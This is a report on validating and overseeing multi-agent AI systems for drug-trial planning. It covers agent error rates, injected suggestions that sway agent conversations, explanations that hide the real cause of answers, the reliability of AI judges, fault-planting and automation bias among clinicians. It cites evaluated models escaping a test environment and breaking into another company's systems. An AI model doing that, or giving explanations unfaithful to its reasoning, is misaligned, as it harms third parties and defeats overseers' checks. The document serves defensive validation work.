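A: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w

B: 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w.

A ranks first only when w is above 4/7, or 57%, so a system recommends A if it sets the weight at 60% and B if it sets it at 50%. The medical director should therefore ask for the weight at which the ranking changes. The director can also test the system by adding a design that is worse than one of the others on every goal. The added design should never rank first, whatever the weights.

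*VITAL*'s four examples don't show how often errors occur, but Zhu and colleagues measured rates for some kinds of error. Where a system chose its own specialists, 22.7% of the assignments did not fit the case. One system, for example, convened a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist, to discuss a slide of cervical tissue. In 28.8% of cases, the agent that combined the opinions relied on another agent's title instead of checking the evidence. In 98.4% of runs, an agent repeated its first view at least once during the discussion without going back to the case. The rate per check was 87%.

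Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In another case, three simulated specialists picked the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the summarising agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Similarly, three agents in the heart-failure system might all recommend a 12-month trial, one because readmissions come early, one because they come late, and one because of the budget.

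These rates come from exam questions answered without patient databases or tools, so they don't measure coding errors or failed queries, which may well be the most common errors in a system that works mainly by querying records. In EmulatRx's preprint, the strongest model made 12 errors in the queries for five trials. That is better evidence about these kinds of error, but the sample is very small.

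### How one confident message can steer the rest

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inserting suggestions into the agents' conversation. The system had five agents, all built on GPT-4.1. Four played a patient, a doctor, a specialist and a source of test results. The fifth inserted the suggestions, so no humans intervened, despite the paper's title. The doctor agent had ten exchanges with the patient agent and up to five with the specialist before giving its diagnosis.

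Without suggestions, the doctor agent correctly diagnosed 58% of 214 cases from MedQA, a question set based on US medical licensing exams. Liu and colleagues then inserted a right or wrong suggestion into smaller groups of cases, at a point where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had shifted sharply. The ranges below cover suggestions with and without a stated reason.

| Cases and timing | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
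|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, one suggestion | 50% | 56–60% | 48% |
| 25 cases, while talking to the patient | 60% | 60–64% | 32% |
| 25 cases, while talking to the specialist | 60% | 52–60% | 40–48% |
| 25 cases, during both conversations | 60% | 60–76% | 36–40% |

According to the abstract, wrong or biased suggestions lowered accuracy by up to 6%, but that figure leaves out the larger falls in the 25 cases. Neither group gives a precise estimate of the effect. Among the 50 cases, the fall from 50% to 48% amounts to one case. Among the 25, the largest fall is from 15 correct diagnoses to eight, but in these cases the doctor agent had changed course sharply in both conversations, so it was probably easier to sway. The abstract's gain of up to 40% from right suggestions is even less reliable. It seems to depend on a baseline of 19%, which is impossible with 25 cases because each case changes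 accuracy by four percentage points.

The study suggests that one confident message can change the final answer substantially when the agents are undecided. In the heart-failure system, that message could come from an agent doing its normal job. When the adherence agent reports that 3,000 patients miss their tablets, the simulated cardiologist has no more basis for rejecting the figure than the doctor agent had for rejecting a suggestion. Even correct suggestions had a drawback in Liu and colleagues' runs, because the doctor agent tended to settle on a diagnosis sooner after receiving one and sometimes skipped the specialist.

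The company can save each agent's answer from before the discussion and make every message that repeats a claim include the query or document behind it. It can also give one later agent the source data without the earlier conclusions. This last measure costs the most, but it's the only one that could reveal a wrong count.

### Why written reasoning may not explain an answer

A model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the real cause. Faithfulness matters when looking for errors because agents usually write out their reasons, and a reviewer will want to check those first.

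In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA questions with hints that pointed to wrong options. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hints had clearly caused most of the wrong answers, yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned them in their explanations, and Claude did so in about half. A reviewer who read only the explanations would usually have found medical arguments for the wrong option and no mention of the hint. Models released since then may mention such influences more often, but the company would have to test that.

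In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then deleted the quoted words, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

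These results don't mean that 77% or 90% of the stated reasons were false. If a patient has swollen ankles, breathlessness and fluid in the lungs, a good doctor may use all three signs but would still reach the same diagnosis if one were missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time can't detect such combinations. Chance, by contrast, lowers these figures. When Bolla and colleagues repeated questions unchanged, the models answered consistently in about 88% of runs on average, so some answers would probably have changed even with no step removed.

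The same weakness affects Bolla and colleagues' most striking claim, that explanations were less faithful for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). When a model is less certain of an answer, it is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to change its answer after any alteration to the question. They also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. This measure may mostly reflect differences in wording, because one model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. The study is a small preprint, and some figures differ between its tables.

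The hint experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that nobody can score faithfulness from the output alone, since an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasons played no part in it. A tester has to change something and observe the result. Reviewers can still read the reasoning for leads, but they should base their verdict on the queries, the retrieved documents and the tools' output. Fan and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating observable actions over unverifiable reasoning.

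### How far to trust an AI judge

The log of a single run can fill hundreds of pages, so developers often have another language model read it, as IQVIA does with its reviewer agent. Zhu and colleagues checked their AI auditor against clinicians more carefully than most. Three medical experts independently assessed 400 of its verdicts. Agreement between the auditor and the experts' majority view was 0.73 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the experts was 0.63. The auditor's higher score does not show that it is better than an expert, because a majority vote is steadier than any single opinion and so easier to agree with.

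Zhu and colleagues also report that the auditor detected 96.5% of the faults, but this figure depends heavily on how they chose the sample. Experts checked 200 verdicts in which the auditor had reported a fault and 200 in which it had reported none. They rejected 48 of the first group and found six missed faults in the second. In ordinary use, "no fault" verdicts would be far more common, so the auditor would miss a larger share of the faults.

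Suppose the auditor flags 500 of 10,000 steps and the same error rates apply. It would be right about 76% of the flagged steps, or 380. It would miss faults in 3% of the other 9,500, or 285. It would then have detected

380 ÷ (380 + 285) = 57%

of all faults. Six misses are too few to fix the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 74%. A company that relied on the published 96.5% would greatly overestimate its protection against rare faults.

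The auditor was best at simple checks, such as whether an agent's specialty suited the question. It scored 0.97 on these, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.74 at judging whether the case supported a statement, which is the check the heart-failure company needs most. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the ambiguity of clinical text. However, the experts agreed with one another more than usual on this question (0.72, against an average of 0.63), so the lower score probably has more to do with the auditor than with the text.

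Fan and colleagues note that AI judges also tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own model. They advise developers to check that a judge agrees with clinicians before relying on its scores. A judge is also likely to share the agents' gaps in knowledge, just as agents built on one model share each other's. If neither the adherence agent nor the judge accounts for purchases missing from insurance claims, the judge will approve the agent's count.

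Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues measured how often a judge misses the same faults as the agents it checks. The company can measure this by planting faults and recording which ones the agents corrected and which ones the judge reported. If a judge reports 90% of the faults the agents had already corrected but 30% of those they had overlooked, its average detection rate greatly overstates how much it adds. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the steps the judge approved, because any faults it missed will be among them.

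### Logging, replaying and disturbing a run

Testing starts with a complete log of the trajectory. *VITAL* recommends recording the user's request, the instructions, the plans, the retrieved sources, every tool call with its settings and output, errors and retries, the model and agent versions, the final output, and what people did with it. The heart-failure company should also record the data version and the exact text that passed between agents.

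The agents must not be able to alter the log. *VITAL* cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under evaluation exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The paper concludes that a company should treat its test environment as part of the system under validation. A planning system is much less likely to carry out such an attack, but a log that its agents can edit would be poor evidence after any failure.

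The company can then replay the run, starting by rerunning the saved queries on the saved data. This should reproduce the original numbers; if it doesn't, the record is incomplete. Next, the company corrects the output of one step and reruns the later agents. For example, it might replace the 3,000 patients reported to miss their tablets with the true figure of 1,800. If the recommendation changes, that step affects it. If the recommendation stays the same, either the count was irrelevant to the decision or the later agents did not use it, and the log should help the company tell which.

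Testers can change one input and check whether the system responds as it should, having written down the expected effect beforehand. For example, adding the missing purchases to the data lowers the share of patients who fail to collect their tablets from 30% to 18%. That is below the company's 25% threshold, so the system should advise against the plan. Renaming the hospitals or reordering the patients should change nothing. Each test needs several runs with and without the change, because single runs could differ by chance. If the system recommends the plan in 18 of 20 runs without the correction and three of 20 with it (invented figures), the correction almost certainly made the difference.

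Removing a data source is an even simpler test. Without pharmacy claims, the system can't estimate how many patients refill their prescriptions, so it should report that. If it still gives an estimate, such as 30%, an agent has invented the figure, copied it from an earlier run or taken it from a published study without citing it. The testers should remove each source in turn, and also try a source that is a year out of date, because an agent may be less likely to notice an outdated file than a missing one.

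Repeated runs reveal faults that occur only sometimes. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and 59 runs have a 95% chance. Repetition can't reveal a fault that occurs every time. The adherence agent would leave out the cash purchases in all 59 runs and give the same wrong answer.

### Planting faults

The heart-failure company also needs to know how many faults its checks would miss, which the tests of the system's behaviour above don't show. Fan and colleagues recommend injecting faults, such as failed, missing or contradictory tool outputs, to see whether an agent detects them, though they give no detection rates. The company could do this on a copy of its system, with several faults for every row of the table of errors. These could include a wrong diagnosis code, a caveat deleted from a message, and a hidden change in the weight on speed.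 The reviewers should know that some logs contain planted faults, but not which ones or how many.

Suppose the testers plant 40 faults and the reviewers find 30, or 75%. The reviewers also find 12 real errors. If they find both kinds at the same rate, there were about 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 real errors, and they missed about four. With only 40 planted faults, the detection rate could be from 60% to 86%, so there could be between 14 and 20 real errors.

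Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, because testers tend to plant mistakes they already know about. When they are, the estimate of missed errors will be too low. The company should also calculate a detection rate for each type of fault, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, the 30 detected faults might include all 20 coding errors but only 10 of the 20 hand-off errors. The best source of realistic faults is the company's own record of past mistakes, and the cash purchases should come first.

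### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can provide another estimate, without planted faults, by separately reading the same logs. Ecologists use the same method to count animals they can't all catch. In a hypothetical review, the first reviewer finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, including 16 that the first also found. Together they find 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors.

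The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all errors, her 20 must be two thirds of the total, so

estimated total = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30.

About two errors therefore remain beyond the 28 the reviewers found. Even if all the assumptions hold, the true total could be as high as about 33 by chance.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error does not make the other more likely to find it. In practice, some errors are easier for every reviewer to find than others. The next table shows one way the same review results could have arisen, with 18 errors in the text of the reports and 30 that were harder to find in the database queries.

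| Where the errors are | True number | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reports | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Database queries | 30 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

The reviewers' results are the same as before, so the formula still gives 30. But there are actually 48 errors, so 20 remain rather than the two the formula implies. The reviewers' reports overlapped so much that both looked thorough, although each had found only about a fifth or less of the errors in the queries. An AI judge makes a poor second reviewer for the same reason if it tends to miss what the first reviewer misses. The estimate is also too low if the second reviewer has seen the first one's notes.

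Reviewers with different skills cause the opposite error. A pharmacist who checks medicine histories and a programmer who reads queries will find more errors between them but few in common, so the formula will overestimate the total. The company should still choose such a pair, because finding errors matters more than counting them. It can then check the count by planting faults. In the example, the two original reviewers together found ten of the 30 errors in the queries. If the company had planted 15 faults there, the reviewers would probably have found only about five, which would have shown that far more than two errors remained.

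## Keeping clinicians answerable and supervising the system in use

Reviewers will always miss some faults, so the company has to decide in advance who is accountable for a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Several clinicians deal with the consequences of one planning run, sometimes ten years apart, and they know and control different things, so the usual answer of having a clinician sign off is not enough.

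### Who can know what

| Clinicians | What they can know | What they control | What they rarely see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who approve a development decision | The question, the report and, if they ask, the queries behind it | Whether the company adopts the enrolment rule | How real patients fare under the rule |
| Trial investigators | The approved protocol and the participants in front of them | The participants' care, and whether each person meets the criteria | The query that produced the criteria |
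| Doctors who later prescribe the product | The label, the published results and their own patient | Whether this patient receives the product | Whom the trial enrolled or left out by mistake |

In the heart-failure example, only the medical director could have asked how the adherence agent handled cash purchases. An investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at one hospital, might notice that many participants already take every tablet. She can't rewrite the enrolment rule, but she can report the problem if the company has told her whom to contact. A family doctor who later reads that the weekly tablet had no clear benefit can't discover that the trial enrolled the wrong people. The director should therefore answer for the enrolment rule, the investigator for the participants' care and for reporting what she sees, and the family doctor for his own prescriptions.

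A simulated cardiologist can't be held responsible for a decision, because that would mean explaining the decision, correcting it if it is wrong and bearing some of the consequences. An agent has no medical licence to suspend and no money to pay damages. Its explanations may have little to do with what caused its output, and the vendor may have replaced its model before the trial results are reported. If a company writes "cardiology agreed" in the minutes when only an agent did, it has recorded an approval that no person gave.

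MIRA diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians in a simulation, which is a good reason to take an agent's output seriously. Requiring a human signature may add delay, but someone still has to inform participants and stop the trial if the advice was wrong. However, naming a clinician who never had a real chance to catch the error protects the company and punishes the clinician without making anyone safer.

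### What a reviewer needs

*VITAL* counts human oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain harm. The timing of the review also matters. A reviewer at the end can reject an implausible recommendation but won't detect a missing record that the screen doesn't show. A reviewer who gives approval at the start has little control over what the agents do next.

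The heart-failure company could hold reviews after the supervisor agent defines the patient group, after the adherence agent produces its count, and before the enrolment rule enters the protocol. The pharmacist is best placed to do the second review, where she can see the 3,000 patients and the query that found them. A medical director who receives 60 pages the evening before a board meeting doesn't have enough time to review them, and he also lacks authority if the chief executive can overrule him without leaving a record.

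*VITAL* also suggests a division of duties among the organisations involved.

| Organisation or team | Suggested duties |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Running the model, documenting releases, security updates |
| Infrastructure provider | Deployment tools, limits on computing resources, reliability |
| Implementation team | How agents pass work on, what they retrieve, which tools they use, what they log |
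| Sponsor | Intended use, suitability of the data, acceptance of risk, training, supervision |
| Quality and governance staff | Approving the validation plan, the remaining risk and the rules for revalidation |

This is mostly sensible because each duty goes to whoever can carry it out, but the data are the weak point. Sponsors remain accountable for whether the data suit the purpose, yet a claims vendor may be the only party that knows how many prescription fills went through a second insurer. IQVIA, whose staff helped write the framework, sells such data. The heart-failure company's contracts should therefore give it the right to know about gaps in coverage, and to be told about changes to the linkage method and new model versions before they take effect.

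### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The most direct recent test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

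Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The other three recommendations were the same in both groups, so nearly all of the gap must come from the altered cases, which implies a fall of about 28 points in each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who did was probably larger. Twenty hours of training didn't prevent flawed advice from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

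Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians, using six cases and three deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone. The other also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. The warned group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that all the models share, such as overlooking purchases missing from claims.

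Citations and explanations have mixed effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

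Wrong AI answers were more dangerous when they seemed well sourced. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 if they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The difference is still large enough to concern a company whose agents attach a reference to every claim.

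Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 US radiologists to assess 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, while the other two outputs gave no clear gain. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% in the other two AI groups.

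This is weaker evidence for showing the reasoning than it appears, because GPT-4's own diagnoses were also more often right when it reasoned in steps (80%, against 75% for the bare diagnosis). When all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, so a company shouldn't count an agent's explanation as a safeguard.

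### Agreement is not always deference

Clinicians who agree with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and the difference could be chance. The paper lists the system's maker as an affiliation, but the data are public.

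The same caution applies to a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists' final diagnoses matched its error in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's error. They could have started out correct in at most 39 of the 120, so the AI misled them in at least 31% of the cases where it could have. The equivalent figure in Chanda and colleagues' study was 17 of 48, or 35%. The pathologists' tendency to give way was similar, but it did little harm because the AI was so rarely wrong.

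*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older and more alarming study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a real referral chatbot, which found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had its help and those who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but the analysis didn't examine how they responded to wrong advice.

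### From the bedside to the committee

These studies all tested individual clinicians on patients, mostly with a known diagnosis. None tested a committee choosing a trial population, so their effect sizes don't apply to that task.

Committees have weeks instead of minutes to decide, and they include statisticians and other people who may disagree. But nobody on a committee knows from experience how many of 10,000 patients paid cash, so members can't compare the AI's answer with their own knowledge as a dermatologist can for skin disease. According to the review of medical education mentioned above, people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. Committee members may also want the answer to be yes, and they won't learn for years whether they were wrong. I expect committees to defer more on facts such as the adherence count, and less on open questions such as whether a trial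 would burden participants too much.

Whether advice helps overall also depends on how often the committee and the agents are each right when the other is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians adopted the AI's advice in 64% of the cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 35% of the cases where only they were right. Suppose a committee behaves the same way, and that only the agents are right on 5% of decisions and only the committee is right on 15% (invented figures). The committee then gains 0.05 × 64% = 3.2 percentage points in accuracy and loses 0.15 × 35% = 5.3 points, so it would decide better without the agents. The physicians in the study improved because only the AI was right in 23% of cases, while only they were right in 7%.

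The company could measure this by giving 12 of its own clinicians eight briefing papers each, half with a planted error such as the uncorrected adherence count, and comparing how often they approve the flawed and sound versions. The 96 decisions would give a rough estimate, and the exercise would take each clinician about a day.

### Designs for human review

The table compares the cost of five designs for a company that asks 200 planning questions a year and pays specialists $300 an hour. All the times and prices are invented.

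| Design | Time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sign-off of the finished report | 5 minutes each | $5,000 |
| Written reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | 15 minutes each | $15,000 |
| Full review of 20 randomly chosen runs | 15 hours each | $90,000 |
| Judging the question before seeing the output | 3 hours each | $180,000 |
| A second specialist who works independently | 3 hours each | $180,000 |

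Having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's is the most intuitive protection, but the evidence for it is modest. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all recorded an answer first and still abandoned correct answers. The main advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record. If the medical director wrote "enrol everyone recently admitted" on Monday and approved the agents' narrower rule on Thursday, a colleague can ask what changed his mind.

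A second specialist helps much more if the review is independent. If two specialists each catch 60% of serious errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second sees the first's approval and therefore catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the total is 68% at the same cost. The second specialist should also have access to different evidence, as the pharmacist does.

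Many systems ask for a reason only when someone rejects the advice, which makes accepting it easier. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that difference. Reviewers may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time, so the form should ask for something specific, such as which source they opened and what finding would have reversed the decision. None of the trials above tested this design.

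Reviewing a sample of runs measures how often the system goes wrong but doesn't protect individual decisions from its errors. If 20 of 200 runs contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only two do, the chance is 19%.

Routine sign-off costs little, names a person and catches absurd results. But a reviewer who reads only the finished report lacks the information that *VITAL* requires, and after a long run of good recommendations is more likely to approve the next one without checking it. The signature can also lead everyone else to assume that somebody checked. The heart-failure company would do better to have the reviewer judge first and to use a second specialist for the few decisions that shape a trial, and to rely on written reasons and sampling for the rest. If ten of the 200 questions shape a trial, judging first and using a second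 specialist would together cost $18,000 a year.

### Rules on responsibility

Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), a drug trial's sponsor may transfer tasks to a service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. The investigator is responsible for the trial at her own site, including work she delegates, and a qualified physician must make the medical decisions about participants. The investigator can't depart from the protocol on her own initiative except to remove an immediate hazard. The guideline doesn't regulate a planning agent as such, but once the agent's enrolment rule enters a protocol, the sponsor is as responsible for it as if a consultant had proposed it.

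Design controls require the pressure sensor's manufacturer to document what the device must do, review the design at planned stages, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that the device serves its users, and control changes. The records must identify who took part in each review. These controls generally don't cover early exploration of ideas, but if the company adopts an agent's proposed alert threshold as a design requirement, the engineers must justify and test it like any other requirement.

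Some software that advises clinicians about patients is exempt under US law from regulation as a device, partly on condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support relaxes the agency's reading of this exemption. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They are especially worried about systems that work alone and call a doctor only for difficult cases, since AI is poor at recognising when it needs help. They also want research on how much information an AI should give a doctor, and in what form, because making its output traceable doesn't answer those questions.

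Makary, then FDA's commissioner, defended the change by saying the agency should promote AI and get out of the way. A better argument is that the change could improve access to care, and Goodman and Morgan accept that patients could get better advice and easier refills. The trials above give each side some support. Clinicians are often more accurate on average when they have AI advice, but letting them inspect the basis for that advice is weak protection if a plausible citation makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

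Once the human oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must ensure they have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A purpose-built trial-planning agent might qualify, but a general commercial model that the company also uses for pricing would be harder to exempt. That model may still fall outside the high-risk category.

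| Rule | Does it reach an internal planning tool? |
|---|---|
| ICH E6(R3) | Not the tool itself, but the sponsor answers for any output that enters a protocol |
| Device design controls | Only where its output becomes part of the sensor's documented design |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, unless the company turns it into a tool for clinicians treating patients |
| EU AI Act | Probably not as a high-risk system; the research exemption depends on how the company built and uses it |

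An internal decision to drop a product could therefore fall outside all four rules. The company's records may be the only way to find out who made the decision and why.

### A decision record for the weekly tablet

*VITAL* provides a template for such a record. The version below applies it to the question of enrolment, with invented names and details.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the first large trial of the weekly tablet enrol only recently admitted patients whose refill records show that they miss their daily tablets? |
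| Decision | No. The company will not use this rule. |
| Judgement before seeing the output | Dr Berg, 3 August: "Probably yes, if at least a quarter of patients miss their tablets." |
| System's recommendation | Yes, based on 3,000 of 10,000 patients (30%) |
| Decisive evidence | The pharmacist found that 80 of 200 patients in this group had collected their tablets, which lowers the share to between 16% and 20%. The company had set a minimum of 25% beforehand. |
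| Evidence against the decision | The pharmacist could trace patients at only two hospitals. Some patients who collect their tablets may not take them. |
| Dissent | Dr Osei, cardiologist: 18% is still a large group in medical need, and the 25% minimum reflects sales forecasts. |
| Applies to | US patients, data from January 2023 to June 2026, the model and queries saved under run 114 |
| Decider and date | Dr Berg, medical director, 21 September 2026 |
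| Reopen if | A larger check finds that fewer than one in six of the 3,000 had collected their tablets; monitored bottles show that many who collect them don't take them; or the company changes the 25% minimum |

The "one in six" comes from the company's own threshold of 25%. If a share m of the 3,000 did collect their tablets, the true figure is 30% × (1 − m), which falls to 25% when m is one sixth. Anyone can apply this condition later without reconstructing the original argument.

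The dissent is worth keeping because Dr Osei objects to the threshold, not the count, so better data alone wouldn't settle the disagreement. If the company reverses its decision, *VITAL* recommends keeping the old record and writing a new one. People can write a record afterwards to make a decision look tidy, so the early judgement and the 25% minimum need dates that nobody can alter.

### When to test again

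An approval covers the system as it was on the day of the tests. The heart-failure company needs a list of events that trigger revalidation, with a person responsible for watching for each one.

| Event | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new heart-failure guideline | The agents recommend an outdated comparator | Retrieval, and every open recommendation that cites the old edition |
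| An insurer changes its coverage rules | The system mistakes a change in payment for a change in clinical preference | The coverage agent, and prescribing before and after the change |
| A revision of diagnosis or procedure codes | A query silently loses or gains patients | Patient counts under the old and new codes, with a sample of charts |
| A new model version or changed instructions | Answers change although the data have not | The full set of planning questions, with repeated runs |
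| A new use, tool or permission | Nobody has tested the system for the new purpose | The context of use, the risk score and the affected tests |

The amount of retesting should match the size of the change. Repeating every test after each monthly data refresh would exhaust the staff, who would soon start skipping tests. A quick comparison of patient counts would be enough for most refreshes, with a full revalidation only if the counts change unexpectedly.

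Model updates need more care because an average can hide new errors. Suppose an update changes the answers to 10 of the company's 60 test questions, and cardiologists who don't know which version is which judge six of the new answers better and four worse. The average has improved slightly, but the system now makes four mistakes it didn't make before, and one could concern patient safety. The company should read all ten changed answers, keep the old version available, and name someone who can switch the system off without calling a meeting.

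Checks early in a trial can also reveal errors. If the company had adopted the faulty enrolment rule, it could have given the first 100 participants monitored bottles for a month before they started the trial treatment. It would have found that about 40 took their daily tablets reliably, and would have learned of the error within months instead of after four years.

### What override rates hide

*VITAL* recommends logging how often people override, edit or ignore the system's output. A falling override rate could mean the system has improved, the questions have become easier or reviewers have stopped paying attention. In both hypothetical examples below, reviewers reject five of 100 recommendations.

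| | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 25 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 3 | 4 |
| Good ones rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 1 | 21 |

A manager who sees only a 5% override rate can't tell whether the recommendations are good or the reviewers have stopped checking them carefully. The company has to review a random sample of accepted recommendations, and it can also plant errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting or accepting a few recommendations without reading them.

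If reviewers record their own view before seeing the advice, the company can calculate two more useful figures: how often they switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. It may take years to learn which answers about trial design were right, but checks on facts such as patient counts can provide these figures within weeks.

### When the system reads its own effects

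After release, the company's products and advice begin to change the records that the agents read. Take two counties that each have 1,000 patients with heart failure and 200 episodes of fluid build-up a year. Clinicians record 90% of episodes in patients with a pressure sensor and 40% in the others (all figures invented). In the first county, 300 patients have sensors, and in the second, 100. If patients with and without sensors are equally ill, the records show

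first county: 200 × (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%) = 110 episodes

second county: 200 × (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%) = 90 episodes.

The system ranks the first county's need as greater and recommends placing the next 400 sensors there. The following year, the records contain 150 episodes in the first county and still 90 in the second. The apparent difference has tripled although the patients are equally ill, and the new data seem to confirm the recommendation.

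Comparing only patients without sensors would reveal the error in this example, because both counties record eight episodes per 100 such patients. In practice, doctors choose who gets a sensor, so the comparison would be less reliable. Introducing the sensor at hospitals in random order is a stronger safeguard, because the hospitals still waiting for it provide a fair comparison group and no one is permanently denied the device. The company should also log when and where each recommendation took effect, and keep an unaltered copy of the data from before release.

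AI tools in clinics create a similar problem. Goodman and Morgan expect software that writes up consultations to start suggesting diagnoses and treatment too. A records agent reading those notes could mistake another model's suggestion for a doctor's independent opinion. The simulated cardiologist might then appear to agree with real cardiologists partly because similar models shaped both opinions. The referral-chatbot trial found no such effect on physicians' notes, but it tested one tool in one setting. The company should ask its data suppliers which hospitals use these tools and when each started, then repeat its comparisons with specialists on notes written before then.
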